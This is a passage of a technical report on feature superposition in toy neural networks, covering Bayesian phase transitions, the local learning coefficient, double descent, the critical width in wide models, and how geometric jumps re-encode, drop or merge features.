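A shape can have a high probability because it fits well or because many slightly different weights fit about equally well. Let $L$ be the lowest loss in the region. Weights whose loss exceeds $L$ by much more than $1/N$ contribute almost nothing to the integral, so the total is roughly $e^{-NL}$ times the volume of weights with a loss within $1/N$ of the lowest. That volume shrinks as $N^{-\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient. Taking the negative logarithm gives

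$$F \approx N L + \lambda \log N + c.$$

The constant $c$ also includes terms that grow more slowly than $\log N$. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory gives the rigorous version of this formula, which holds for large $N$.

In simple cases, one finds $\lambda$ by counting directions in weight space. If the loss rises as the square of the distance in some direction, the weights can move by about $1/\sqrt{N}$ before the loss rises by $1/N$, so that direction multiplies the volume by $N^{-1/2}$ and adds 1/2 to $\lambda$. A direction in which the loss doesn't change adds nothing. A shape with a high $\lambda$ is complex in the sense that it works only if many weights have nearly exact values.

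Doubling $N$ doubles the first term of the free energy but adds only $0.69\,\lambda$ to the second. A simple shape can therefore have the lower free energy when there are few examples, even if it fits worse, but with enough examples a more complex shape that fits better will have the lower free energy.

### From pentagon to hexagon

Chen and colleagues tested this with six features in two dimensions, using the data from their training experiments, where each input has exactly one active feature. The hexagon, which represents all six features, has a loss of 0.04819, compared with 0.06874 for the pentagon, which leaves one out.

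The model has 18 parameters, 12 in $W$ and 6 biases. At the hexagon, the only change that leaves the loss the same is a rotation of the whole shape, so the data constrain 17 directions and $\lambda = 17/2 = 8.5$. At the pentagon, the left-out feature's bias can take any negative value, and its arrow can vary near zero if it stays short enough for the ReLU to set the affected readouts to zero. That frees three more parameters, two for the arrow and one for the bias. The data then constrain only 14 directions, so $\lambda = 7$, and representing the sixth feature adds $3/2$ to the complexity.

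The two free energies are equal when

$$N\,\Delta L + \Delta\lambda\,\log N + \Delta c = 0,$$

where each $\Delta$ is the hexagon's value minus the pentagon's. With $\Delta L = -0.02055$ and $\Delta\lambda = 1.5$, and ignoring the constant, the crossing is at about 445 examples (author's calculation). Chen and colleagues predict 601 because they include a constant that comes from the prior.

The prior on each parameter is a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, so its density falls as $e^{-\|w\|^2/2}$. The hexagon has more arrows than the pentagon, its arrows are longer, and its biases are more negative. Half the sum of its squared parameters is 6.378, compared with 3.624 for the pentagon, so $\Delta c = 2.754$. This difference lowers the hexagon's probability at every $N$ and moves the crossing to a larger training set.

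The table shows how the balance changes (author's calculation from these numbers).

| $N$ | Advantage of the hexagon's better fit | Cost of its complexity | Cost from the prior | Odds, hexagon to pentagon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4.1 | 7.9 | 2.8 | 1 to 730 |
| 400 | 8.2 | 9.0 | 2.8 | 1 to 34 |
| 500 | 10.3 | 9.3 | 2.8 | 1 to 6 |
| 600 | 12.3 | 9.6 | 2.8 | about even |
| 700 | 14.4 | 9.8 | 2.8 | 6 to 1 |
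| 1,000 | 20.6 | 10.4 | 2.8 | 1,700 to 1 |

The shapes themselves are separate, but probability moves from one to the other over a couple of hundred examples.

### What the sampler found

To check the prediction, Chen and colleagues drew weights from the posterior with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method that moves through weight space and, if it runs well, visits each region in proportion to its probability. They drew 3,000 samples for each of ten random training sets at each $N$. They classified the samples by the number of corners in the outline of the arrows and the number of positive biases. The most common shape changed from the pentagon to the hexagon between 600 and 700 examples.

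This agreement is less exact than it looks, because the loss in the free energy formula omits the one half in the stated probability model, which is proportional to $e^{-\|x - x'\|^2/2}$. Including the half halves the weight of the better fit and moves the predicted crossing from 601 to about 1,320 examples (author's calculation). The sampler may have used a version without the half, or the omission may offset an error in the constant. The prior supplies only part of the constant, which leaves out, among other things, how steeply the loss rises around each shape. Chen and colleagues say that the constant terms are not well understood. With the half included, the crossing would return to about 650 if $\Delta c$ were −3 instead of 2.75.

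The sampled transition also appears more gradual than the predicted one. At 1,000 examples, the formula predicts fewer than two pentagons among 3,000 samples, but pentagons still formed a distinct cluster in a run that Chen and colleagues inspected. One likely reason is that the formula uses the expected loss, but the actual loss varies between training sets. In a set of 600 examples, the left-out feature is active about 100 times and adds about 33 to the pentagon's total loss, with a standard deviation of about 4. A change of one standard deviation shifts the odds of a pentagon by a factor of about 70 (author's calculation). The pentagon can also leave out whichever feature matters least in a given training set.

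The method works only within a limited range of training set sizes. Below 400 examples, many samples don't resemble any known shape, so Chen and colleagues advise against reading much into the proportions. At 4,000 examples, the chains get stuck near their starting points. Most chains started in the $5^+$-gon, the pentagon for which the model outputs the left-out feature's average, and only one of those reached the hexagon.

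Two smaller cases also match the theory. With four features, the cross of two digons has zero loss and is the most common shape at every $N$. With five features, the most common shape changes from the cross to the pentagon as $N$ grows.

### Opposing staircases

The training runs showed a similar order, although $N$ stays fixed during training. At each transition, the loss fell and the estimated $\lambda$ rose, a pattern Chen and colleagues call "opposing staircases". The table shows the longest chain of transitions seen in training, with $\lambda$ estimated separately at each shape.

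| Shape | Loss | Estimated $\lambda$ (standard deviation) | Exact $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4^{++-}$ | 0.153 | 4.1 (0.7) | unknown |
| $4^{+}$ | 0.104 | 5.8 (1.5) | unknown |
| $5$ | 0.069 | 7.7 (0.9) | 7 |
| $5^{+}$ | 0.062 | 9.9 (1.3) | 8.5 |

The 4-gons have no exact values because the curvature of the loss there depends on the direction of movement away from the shape, so counting directions doesn't produce a single value.

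The estimator samples weights near the current ones and measures how much their average loss exceeds the current loss. This works as long as the samples stay near the same shape. At high-loss 4-gons, the sampler sometimes moved to a shape with lower loss, which made the estimate negative. For the table, Chen and colleagues chose the sampler's step size by hand and discarded runs where this happened. They couldn't do this during training because they didn't know in advance which shapes a training run would reach, so the training curves include negative values. The order of the shapes in those curves still agrees with the theory.

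### Does every jump in training have a Bayesian counterpart?

From these results, Chen and colleagues propose the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, that every dynamical transition from one shape to another has a Bayesian phase transition between the same two shapes. A rise in $\lambda$ matters here because training lowers the loss. If the new shape also had a lower $\lambda$ and a lower constant, its free energy would be lower at every $N$, and the two curves would never cross.

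For most of the observed transitions, the free energy curves cross. For example, the curves for the $4^+$-gon and the pentagon are predicted to cross at about 380 examples. The evidence is inconclusive for $4^{++---} \to 4^{+--}$ and $4^{+---} \to 4^{--}$. In both, the estimated $\lambda$ rises by no more than 0.2, while the standard deviations of the estimates are between 0.8 and 1.0. These curves would cross at roughly 23 and 14 examples (author's calculation), far below the range in which Chen and colleagues trust the formula.

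The hypothesis doesn't hold in reverse. The transition from pentagon to hexagon is the clearest Bayesian transition in the study, but no training run made it, even with 1,000 examples, where the hexagon dominates the sampled posterior. The posterior depends on the loss and volume of each region, whereas moving between regions in training also requires a path that training can follow. Chen and colleagues accept that the two kinds of transition need not be related, and suggest that this one may occur in training with low probability.

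Even a confirmed counterpart may mean little, because the definition requires only that two shapes swap places in the ranking by free energy. Neither has to be the most probable shape overall. For example, the last step of the longest chain goes from the pentagon to the $5^+$-gon. By the formula, the $5^+$-gon overtakes the pentagon at about 1,590 examples, but the hexagon overtakes the $5^+$-gon at about 200. The $5^+$-gon is therefore not the most probable shape at any $N$ (author's calculation), although training runs ended at that shape.

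### A benchmark in which the estimate falls

In *Dead-Direction Signatures*, Shirodkar and Narayanan (2026) report a change in the opposite direction. They test lower-compute alternatives to the local learning coefficient, using a toy model with six features and two dimensions as one of their benchmarks. At the model's main transition, around step 250, the estimated coefficient fell from 0.243 to 0.075 and the loss fell from 0.0013 to 0.00082.

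This doesn't necessarily contradict the opposing staircases, because the higher estimate comes from step 0, when the weights are still random. Chen and colleagues instead compare shapes at which training pauses. Random weights are generally not near a minimum or any other critical point, so an estimate there doesn't count constrained directions and is a poor measure of how complex a solution is.

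The data also differ. At a sparsity of 0.999, about 99.4 per cent of inputs with six features are empty, while Chen and colleagues' data contain no empty inputs. The rarity of informative inputs may explain why both estimates are so small. A coefficient of 0.243 corresponds to about half a constrained direction, compared with 14 constrained directions for Chen and colleagues' pentagon. Shirodkar and Narayanan also made each feature 0.85 times as important as the one before and trained with Adam, an optimiser that scales the step for each weight separately.

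The result comes from a single training run. Shirodkar and Narayanan list the calibrated sampler settings for their other test problems but not for the toy model. Their other measures show that the hidden activations changed substantially. The smallest singular value of these activations, which measures their spread in the direction where they vary least, rose eightfold. The benchmark therefore shows that the estimate responds to a large change in the model, but it doesn't test whether $\lambda$ rises from one plateau to the next.

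### Storing examples instead of features

In Chen and colleagues' experiments, each feature appears more than 30 times on average, even in a training set of 200 examples. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, studied the opposite case, where most features appear rarely or never in the training set. Their toy model had two hidden dimensions and 10,000 features with a sparsity of 0.999, and they rescaled every input to length 1. They trained separate models on training sets of different sizes, with 50,000 weight updates that each used the full set.

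With few examples, the model stores the data points instead of the features. The hidden vectors $h = Wx$ of the training examples form a regular polygon with one corner per example, while the columns of $W$ are scattered irregularly in the plane.

This is possible because the examples hardly overlap. Each has about 10 active features out of 10,000, and only about 1 in 100 pairs of examples shares a feature (author's calculation). An example therefore acts like a feature that is never active at the same time as another. Every input has length 1, so an example also always has the same strength, which makes it easier to store than a feature whose value varies.

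Suppose the examples don't overlap at all and their hidden vectors have length $\ell$. For the model to reconstruct each example exactly, a cut-off $\beta$ must reduce the signal from the example itself to 1 and the signals from its neighbours to zero or less:

$$\ell^2 - \beta = 1, \qquad \ell^2\cos\frac{2\pi}{N} - \beta \leq 0.$$

Both conditions hold if $\ell^2 \geq 1/(1 - \cos(2\pi/N))$. Five examples need a length of about 1.2, and thirty need about 6.8 (author's calculation). With unlimited numerical precision, the model could store any number of such examples in two dimensions, as Henighan and colleagues note, but the vectors would have to get longer as examples were added. Henighan and colleagues trained with weight decay, and the lengths peaked at around 30 examples.

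Applying the formula for feature dimensionality to the hidden vectors of the training examples shows how what the model stores changes. On small training sets, each example's dimensionality is $2/N$, as expected when $N$ examples form the corners of a polygon and share two dimensions. From about 5,000 examples onwards, five features form a pentagon, and the model largely ignores the other 9,995. The dimensionality of each of those five features is clearly below the usual 2/5, probably because the ignored features still have short vectors, which together increase the formula's denominator.

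Between these two regimes, neither the examples nor the features form a clear shape, and the loss on new data peaks. Henighan and colleagues averaged this test loss over four training sets of each size, so a single unlucky set didn't cause the peak. At about 1.01, the peak loss was slightly worse than that of a model that always outputs zero, which is exactly 1 because every input has length 1. Researchers call this rise and fall in test loss "double descent". It also appeared in models with more than two hidden dimensions. In some ranges, adding dimensions or examples raised the test loss.

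The free energy formula for the pentagon and the hexagon doesn't explain this peak. It relies on the training loss being close to the loss on new data, which is reasonable for 18 parameters and several hundred examples. But Henighan and colleagues' two-dimensional model has 30,000 parameters, and a polygon of stored examples can have a low training loss and still fail on new inputs. Henighan and colleagues also studied trained models, not a posterior, so their result doesn't establish a Bayesian phase transition.

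### When the features appear

Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher, replicated the two regimes and the peak in a comment published with the paper. In his replication, the messy range began at about 100 examples, compared with 700 in the paper, and the features appeared at about 20,000 instead of 5,000. His test losses reached 5,000 instead of 1.01. Neither he nor Henighan and colleagues found out why the results differed. Marius Hobbhahn, then a doctoral student at the University of Tübingen, also found double descent with a tenth as many features and lower sparsity, and with other loss functions.

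Jermyn then tested two explanations for when the model begins to store features. The first was that the polygon of examples fails once weight decay stops its vectors from growing any further. In that case, stronger weight decay should make the features appear at smaller training set sizes, but it had no visible effect. The second explanation was that the model needs to see each feature several times, in different combinations, to tell it apart from the others. This fits better. Across very different sparsities, features appeared once each had occurred about ten times in the training set, or when

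$$N(1 - S) \approx 10.$$

At a sparsity of 0.999, the rule gives about 10,000 examples, which is between the two observed thresholds. The rule fit less well in models with more hidden dimensions.

A model can also store both examples and features. Jermyn trained one on 30,000 examples, enough for it to learn features, but included one example five times. The model arranged four features and the repeated example in a pentagon, with the example taking the place of the fifth feature. Repeating an example only two or three times did not have this effect.

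## Whether the jumps persist with many features and dimensions

The regular shapes described so far formed in models with at most a few dozen hidden dimensions. Guo and colleagues used much wider hidden layers in their models with 10,000 features. An average of $E = 50$ features were active per input, a density of 0.005. All features were equally important and, in the main experiment, equally frequent. Active features took values between 0 and 2. Training started from random vectors of length 1 and ran for 30,000 steps, each on new inputs.

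In narrow models, the features split into two groups, even though nothing in the data distinguishes them. The arrows in one group have lengths of around 1, and those in the other have lengths close to 0. Within each group, the lengths are nearly equal, and so are the biases. As the hidden layer gets wider, more features belong to the first group, until the second is empty at the critical width, $m^*$. With 50 active features, models with 350 or more dimensions represent every feature.

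To count represented features without choosing a cut-off, Guo and colleagues use the participation ratio

$$r = \frac{\big(\sum_i \|W_i\|^2\big)^2}{\sum_i \|W_i\|^4}.$$

If $k$ arrows have the same length and the rest have length zero, $r = k$. The order parameter $r/n$ rises continuously to 1. Ten runs with different random seeds gave almost the same loss and the same $r/n$, whereas runs of the smallest models on identical data could end in different shapes.

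The count $r$ exceeded $m$ at every width, so features shared dimensions on both sides of the transition. At 350 dimensions, there are about 29 features per dimension. A digon holds two per dimension, and the square antiprism, the densest shape in the 400-feature experiment, holds 2.67. The features in the wide model must therefore be arranged in some other way.

### Interference as noise

In a digon, each readout receives false signals from a single partner. In the wide model, each readout overlaps slightly with thousands of features, and about 50 of them are active at once. Guo and colleagues treat the sum of these small signals as random noise with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. For arrows of length 1, its variance is

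$$\sigma^2 = rp \cdot \frac{4}{3} \cdot \frac{r - m}{m(r-1)}.$$

The first factor is the average number of represented features that are active, and 4/3 is the mean square of an active value. The last factor is the smallest mean squared overlap that $r$ unit vectors can have in $m$ dimensions, called the Welch bound. When $r$ is much larger than $m$, the bound is about $1/m$, the same as for randomly chosen directions, so Guo and colleagues call this the random-projection approximation. At 350 dimensions, a typical overlap is about 0.05, and the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.43, compared with an average signal of 1 (author's calculation).

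The approximation assumes that $r$ of the $n$ features have arrows of equal length and the rest have none. Guo and colleagues then find the $r$, arrow length and bias that minimise the loss. The result closely matches the trained models' $r/n$ and loss, though it slightly overestimates the loss once all features are represented.

### Where the critical width comes from

Dropping a feature adds about $\tfrac{4}{3}p$ to the loss, whatever the width. Representing it adds an error that depends on the noise. Nearly all readouts are inactive on any given input, so the bias has to suppress noise in thousands of them. For very sparse data, the best cut-off is about $\sqrt{2\log(1/p)}$ standard deviations. This cut-off also distorts true signals, and the resulting error per represented feature is

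$$L_{\text{rep}} \approx \frac{2}{3}\,\frac{p^2 r}{m}\,\log\frac{1}{p}.$$

Combining the two errors gives the average loss per feature, here rearranged by the author:

$$L \approx \frac{4}{3}\,p\left[1 - \frac{r}{n} + \frac{m^*}{2m}\Big(\frac{r}{n}\Big)^2\right], \qquad m^* = E\log\frac{n}{E}.$$

The term $-r/n$ is the benefit of representing more features. The last term is interference, which grows as the square of $r/n$ because each new feature adds noise to all the others. At any width, this expression has a single minimum, at $r/n = m/m^*$ below the critical width and at $r/n = 1$ above it.

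With 50 active features, $m^*$ is 265, and the formula gives these values:

| Hidden dimensions | Fraction represented | Loss, relative to dropping every feature |
|---|---|---|
| 66 | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| 132 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 265 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 530 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 1,060 | 1 | 0.13 |

The formula holds only when $\log(n/E)$ is large, and trained models don't follow it exactly. For example, it implies a constant number of features per dimension below $m^*$, but in trained models this number peaks near the transition. The critical width does scale as predicted. When Guo and colleagues divided the width by $E\log(n/E)$, the transitions for different values of $E$ lined up.

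Far below the critical width, dropped features account for most of the loss, which is proportional to $E$ and depends only weakly on width. Far above it, the loss falls as $1/m$ and grows roughly as $E^2$. At the transition, the loss is still about half of what it would be if the model stored nothing, so a model can represent features without reading them accurately.

The same expression, $E\log(n/E)$, appears in compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. Shi and colleagues explain that decoders that search for the sparsest explanation can recover $k$ active features exactly with a width proportional to $k\log(n/k)$. A single linear map that must work for every combination of active features needs a width that grows almost as $k^2$. The toy model's simpler readout presumably works with the smaller width because training only minimises its average error.

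### Compared with the pentagon's collapse

Both changes come from the tradeoff between a feature's benefit and its interference, but they differ in how much happens at once. The table compares them using numbers the author calculated from the approximate formulas. To make the comparison fair, the wide model crosses its boundary through an increase in feature density, with its width fixed at 265.

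| | Pentagon to two digons | Wide model |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the data | one feature becomes about three times rarer than the others | $E$ rises from 50 to 50.1 |
| Represented features | from 5 to 4 | from 10,000 to about 9,984 |
| Interference among the remaining features | two positive neighbours each, then none | noise variance changes by less than 0.1 per cent |
| Competing minima | two, whose losses cross | one, which moves |
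| Slope of the lowest loss | jumps from about 0.06 to about 0.32 | no jump |

When a feature disappears from the pentagon, the others have to rearrange because each feature causes a large part of the interference on its neighbours. In the wide model, one feature contributes about one ten-thousandth of the noise in another's readout, so the others can stay where they are when that feature disappears.

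The fraction $r/n$ changes continuously, but a single feature may well lose its vector abruptly. Below $m^*$, the vector lengths form two separate groups, so each feature is either represented or not. Guo and colleagues trained a new model for each width, so they couldn't follow one feature across the boundary.

### When some features are more frequent

In Guo and colleagues' models with power-law densities, the density of the $i$-th most frequent feature is proportional to $i^{-\epsilon}$. If the average number of active features stays the same, a larger $\epsilon$ raises the critical width, because the model represents the rarest features last. A larger $\epsilon$ also lowers the loss, because frequent features get more of the space.

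The two groups remain distinct only up to an $\epsilon$ of about 1. At $\epsilon = 2$, lengths decline smoothly from frequent to rare features, even in narrow models, so no boundary separates represented features from dropped ones. Neither the count nor the individual features show a clear transition there.

The transition still occurred, but at a higher critical width, when features were correlated so that the number of active features varied more from input to input than it would by chance. This kind of correlation didn't make particular features occur together, so the result doesn't show whether the transition persists with the clusters that form in models trained on real text.

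### Many small jumps, or none

Elhage and colleagues suspected that the smooth loss curves of large models are sums of many small jumps, like the "energy level" jumps in their digon model. A continuous $r/n$ is compatible with that idea, because thousands of features could each jump at a different time.

The loss curve is too noisy to show whether individual features jump. If one of 10,000 features gains an arrow, the loss falls by at most about 0.01 per cent, but it fluctuates by about 0.2 per cent from one batch of 10,000 inputs to the next (author's calculation). Testing for jumps would require recording each feature's length, dimensionality and overlaps throughout a single run. If Elhage and colleagues are right, these measurements should stay flat for long stretches and change in short transitions, at different times for different features, with a few large overlaps appearing or disappearing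 at each transition. If there are no jumps, many features should drift at the same time, through small changes in many overlaps. Guo and colleagues report lengths and overlaps only for finished models.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, did track features separately, though in a model whose arrows can't move. A "student" network learns to copy a "teacher" that multiplies feature $i$ by $i^{-b}$. There are 1,024 features, with densities proportional to $i^{-a}$ and one active feature on an average input. The student computes

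$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^T B W x + \text{bias}),$$

where $W$ holds fixed random directions, and only the square matrix $B$ and the biases change during training.

In the comparison without superposition, every feature has its own dimension, and the student has neither a ReLU nor a bias. The loss is then

$$L(t) = \frac{1}{6}\sum_i i^{-(a+2b)}\exp\!\Big(-\frac{2}{3}\,t\,i^{-a}\Big),$$

with time $t$ measured as training steps multiplied by the learning rate. The student learns frequent features first and rare ones much later. At $t = 1{,}000$, it had learned about 400 of the 1,024. Yet the total is a smooth power law, $t^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha = (a + 2b - 1)/a$.

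With superposition, the errors on all features fell together, and the exponent was close to 1 whatever the values of $a$ and $b$. Without superposition, it would be 0.09 for $a = 1.1$ and $b = 0$. The researchers attribute the uniform pace to each hidden dimension receiving a mix of frequent and rare features, but they have no explanation for the value of 1. This exponent holds only for the middle of training, after which the narrow hidden layer stops the loss from falling further.

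So a smooth curve can come from features that are learned one after another or from features that improve in parallel. In the second case the feature directions are fixed, so superposition can produce a smooth curve without any change in geometry. When the researchers let $W$ train as well, the exponents stayed between 0.99 and 1.08, and the loss was lower by roughly a tenth. They didn't examine whether the feature directions jumped.

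### How random the arrangement is

Guo and colleagues measured overlaps in a variant of their model that forces all arrows to have the same length. In the full-representation phase, this variant behaves almost exactly like the original. The average overlap was $-1/(n-1)$, the lowest possible value, which means the arrows add up to zero, as in a regular polygon. The mean squared overlap was at the Welch bound, so the arrows nearly form a tight frame.

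Neither measurement rules out polygons. Suppose a model has 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, with ten active on an average input. If the features formed 500 regular 20-gons at right angles to one another, both averages would be the same as if the overlaps were spread over all the features, but the noise would be quite different. In the 20-gons, a readout would receive no false signal on 98 per cent of inputs, but a single active neighbour would pass on 95 per cent of its value. With the overlaps spread out, every readout would receive noise with a standard deviation of about 0.11, and a cut-off near 0.3 would remove almost all of it (author's calculations). In the trained models, the noise was close to Gaussian when the hidden layer was narrow relative to the number of features, which fits the spread-out arrangement.

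As $m/n$ increased, the noise became lopsided, with fewer large positive values than a Gaussian. Training had shifted interference towards negative values, which the ReLU removes. Digons rely on the same asymmetry, but here it appears as a slight bias across many overlaps.

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, warn against reading too much into the Welch bound. They compare the interference under a code's best linear readout with the lowest value possible for any code of that size. With all arrows rescaled to length 1, the ratio is

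$$R = \frac{m}{n(n-m)}\Big(\sum_i \frac{1}{h_i} - n\Big),$$

where $h_i$ is the leverage score of feature $i$, its share of the $m$ dimensions. $R$ is 1 exactly when all the shares are equal. Seven random codes had ratios between 1.0000 and 1.0005, so a value near 1 isn't evidence that training found an efficient arrangement. Thirty digons in 30 dimensions also have a ratio of exactly 1, while ten pentagons and ten digons have a ratio of 1.018 (author's calculation). The ratio measures how evenly features share the space and can't distinguish a crystal from a random scatter.

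Borobia and colleagues applied it to 40 published matrices. Of these, 24 came from sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into many sparse features, and 16 were weight matrices from a language model. All 40 had ratios above those of random codes, from 1.0055 to 1.2018. For one small language model, they also compared autoencoders trained on the finished model with autoencoders trained on a copy with random weights. The ratio was between 1.0038 and 1.0065 for the random copy, and higher for the trained model in all ten layers. The unevenness therefore reflects something the model learned. This agrees with Guo and colleagues' finding that frequent features get more space, though Borobia and colleagues didn't measure frequencies. The directions also belong to the autoencoders, and some of them may never be active.

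### What is left of the polytopes

Pentagons and antiprisms depend on the model having few dimensions. In two dimensions, randomly chosen directions have a typical overlap of 0.71, which is far too much for a bias to filter out, so the model does best by arranging features in a regular shape. In 350 dimensions, the typical overlap is 0.05, and the model can spread interference thinly over thousands of features.

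Whether spreading is also better depends on the density. When there are many more features than dimensions, the arrangements can be compared by how much loss each saves per dimension, measured in units of the loss from dropping one feature. At a density of 0.2, digons save about 1.8 and spread-out arrows about 1.2. At a density of 0.02, digons save just under 2 and spread-out arrows more than 3, which is more than even the antiprism can save. These are the author's rough estimates, based on the Gaussian approximation. They suggest that digons could persist in wide models if the features are dense enough, and so could the jump from dedicated dimensions to digons, since its threshold of 4/7 doesn't depend on width. Guo and colleagues' density of 0.005 is well inside the range where spreading is better.

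Some regularity may persist even with many features and dimensions. Guo and colleagues cite a finding by Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, that the arrows of the more frequent features have small and nearly equal overlaps with one another. These arrows resemble an equiangular tight frame. The triangle and the tetrahedron are simple examples of such frames.

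The same work found that the loss of open-source language models falls roughly as $1/m$, as it does in the toy model above the critical width. Chen, Chen and colleagues measured a somewhat steeper fall, as $m^{-1.3}$, in their student network. Shi and colleagues accept the empirical link between superposition and the loss of language models but consider its mechanism unproven. Individual shapes can't be identified from a $1/m$ law, because the law follows from the average squared overlap.

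All these comparisons assume that features occur independently or are interchangeable. Guo and colleagues' noise approximation treats every pair of features alike, so it can't produce shapes like the circle of months that Prieto and colleagues found.

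## What a jump changes in the encoding of a feature

A jump can re-encode a feature that the model still represents, changing its direction, length, bias or overlap with other features. A jump can also change which features the model represents. It can drop a feature, add one that was missing, or merge two into one, after which the model no longer holds their separate values.

Elhage and colleagues also distinguish three outcomes, but theirs describe a feature after training, when it can be absent from the model, in superposition, or alone in its own dimension. In this report, a feature that moves from a shared dimension to its own counts as re-encoded, because the model represents it both before and after the move.

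### Sorting the jumps

One jump often has different outcomes for different features. The table sorts the jumps from the earlier experiments and calculations.

| Jump | Re-encoded | Dropped, gained or merged |
|---|---|---|
| Two features, one dimension: the extra feature joins the first in a digon | the first feature | extra feature gained |
| Two features, one dimension: the extra feature takes over the dimension | the extra feature | first feature dropped |
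| Three features, two dimensions: the extra feature becomes the most important | all three | none |
| Cross to pentagon, as data become sparser | four | one gained |
| Pentagon to two digons, as one feature becomes rarer | four | one dropped |
| Two correlated features collapse into their average | features in the other pairs, if they move | two merged |
| Twelve months go from a circle to digons, as the model gets wider | all twelve | none |
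| Training: $4^{++-} \to 4^{+}$ | one, which gains an opposite partner | one gained |
| Training: $4^{+} \to 5$ | four | one gained |
| Training: $5 \to 5^{+}$ | none | none |
| Pentagon to hexagon, as training examples are added | five | one gained |

Only two of these jumps re-encode features without changing which features the model represents. The step from $5$ to $5^{+}$ changes only the constant that the model outputs for a feature it does not represent. In the other jumps, the model re-encodes features because it starts or stops representing another one.

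In the first row, the first feature's arrow does not move. Its length stays at 1 and its readout stays the same, but it now has an opposite partner, and its readout is wrong when both are active. Even though the arrow itself is unchanged, it makes sense to count overlaps as part of the encoding because they determine when the readout can be trusted. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) treats overlaps similarly, noting that a feature can lose capacity because other, overlapping features grow stronger.

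The effect of the "energy level" jumps that Elhage and colleagues saw during training depends on a feature's dimensionality $D_i$ before and after the jump. A feature the model has not learned has a $D_i$ of 0, so a jump up from 0 means the model has gained the feature, while a jump between two nonzero values means it has re-encoded the feature. In the run that ended in an octahedron, the model first stored mainly whether each correlated set of features was active and later separated the individual features, which is the reverse of merging.

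### Four features that survive a jump

The collapse of the pentagon shows what re-encoding involves. The features are numbered 1 to 5 around the pentagon, and feature 5 is the rare one that the model drops. The other four form a cross made of two digons.

Comparing directions requires first rotating the cross to match the old arrows as closely as possible. In the closest match, the digons pair feature 1 with 3 and feature 2 with 4. Features 1 and 4, the old neighbours of feature 5, turn by 27 degrees, and features 2 and 3 by 9. The dot products below are for arrows of length 1. All numbers in this subsection and the next are the author's calculations.

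| Pairs of features | Angle before and after | Dot product before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 | 72° → 90° | 0.31 → 0 |
| 1–3, 2–4 | 144° → 180° | −0.81 → −1 |
| 1–4 | 144° → 90° | −0.81 → 0 |

The jump changes which pairs of features the model can recover when both are active. In the pentagon with the best arrow length and bias, when features 1 and 4 are both active at 0.8, the model outputs 0 for each of them and 0.40 for feature 5, which is absent. After the jump, features 1 and 4 are at right angles and the model outputs 0.8 for each. When features 1 and 2 are both active at 0.8, their outputs also improve, from 1.15 each to the correct 0.8. Features 1 and 3 still cancel, because they now form a digon.

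So the model represents features 1 and 4 on both sides of the jump, but only afterwards can it represent both at once.

The figure of 27 degrees assumes a regular pentagon and the closest match. The real pentagon stretches before it collapses, with features 1 and 4 moving towards feature 5. This brings them closer to their places in the cross, so the final turn is probably smaller than 27 degrees. But it could also be much larger, because the model may not end up in the closest match. The four surviving features are equally important and equally dense, so pairing 1–2 with 3–4, or 1–4 with 2–3, gives the same loss. Even with the best rotation, at least one feature turns by 81 degrees in the first case and 112 degrees in the second.

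### A readout frozen before the jump

Suppose a researcher copies the pentagon's readout (its five arrows and their biases) and keeps using it after the jump. If all arrows had length 1 and there were no bias, the copy would pick up $\cos 9° = 0.99$ of the signal for features 2 and 3, and $\cos 27° = 0.89$ for features 1 and 4.

The result is worse with the actual arrow lengths and biases. The table lists the outputs when a single feature is active at 1. Unlisted readouts are 0.

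| Active feature | Pentagon, own readout | Cross, frozen pentagon readout | Cross, own readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | feature 1: 1.09; features 2 and 5: 0.14 | feature 1: 0.76; feature 5: 0.55 | feature 1: 1 |
| 2 | feature 2: 1.09; features 1 and 3: 0.14 | feature 2: 0.87; feature 1: 0.25 | feature 2: 1 |
| 5 | feature 5: 1.09; features 1 and 4: 0.14 | all 0 | all 0 |

Features 4 and 3 behave like 1 and 2, as mirror images.

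The frozen readout underestimates the surviving features, but its error on feature 5 is more misleading. The model has dropped feature 5, yet the frozen readout for it fires whenever feature 1 or 4 is strongly active and gives nothing when feature 5 itself is active. Someone who saw only that the readout fires could conclude that the model still represents feature 5.

The error measure $H_i$ is 1 for a readout that always outputs zero. The sum of $H_i$ over the four surviving features is 0.19 in the pentagon. In the cross, the sum is 0 with the model's own readout and 0.57 with the frozen one.

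The opposite jump, from a cross to a pentagon, does more damage to an old readout. Chen and colleagues saw this jump in training runs. A readout copied from the cross has no negative bias to filter out small signals. When the new feature is active at 1, the frozen readouts of its two neighbours each output 0.83. The total error of the four old features rises from 0 to 2.05, as much as if the readout had lost two of them. About 97 per cent of this error comes from false signals. The angle a feature has turned is therefore a poor guide to how well an old readout will work, because the angle doesn't measure where the other features have moved.

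### Why the model's own readout keeps up

The toy model reads features out with $W^T$, so it has no separate readout directions that could become outdated. When a training step rotates or lengthens the vector $W_i$, it changes the readout of feature $i$ in the same way.

The bias is a separate parameter, and training has to adjust it to match the new arrows. If arrows of length 1 had already formed a cross but the biases were still at −0.28, the model would output 0.72 for a feature at 1. In the finished cross, the biases have adjusted as well.

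Networks with separate writing and reading weights lack this built-in link. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* analyses such cases in continual learning, where a network learns one task after another and may lose earlier skills. It describes changes to a feature vector as combinations of rotation and scaling. These changes can do harm by reducing the feature's capacity, and a vector that shrinks to zero can no longer be read out. They can also misalign the vector and its readout while leaving the capacity intact. With the frozen pentagon readout, the four surviving features are misaligned even though their $D_i$ rises from 2/5 to 1/2.

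This suggests a test that separates the three outcomes, which is to fit a new readout after the jump and compare it with the old one:

- If the feature is re-encoded, the new readout recovers it.
- If the model has dropped the feature, no readout recovers it.
- If the model has merged two features, the best readout recovers their average but not the difference between them.

The new readout should include a ReLU or a similar nonlinearity. For independent features, the best linear readout explains only 40 per cent of a feature's variance in a pentagon (author's calculation), compared with 50 per cent in a digon.

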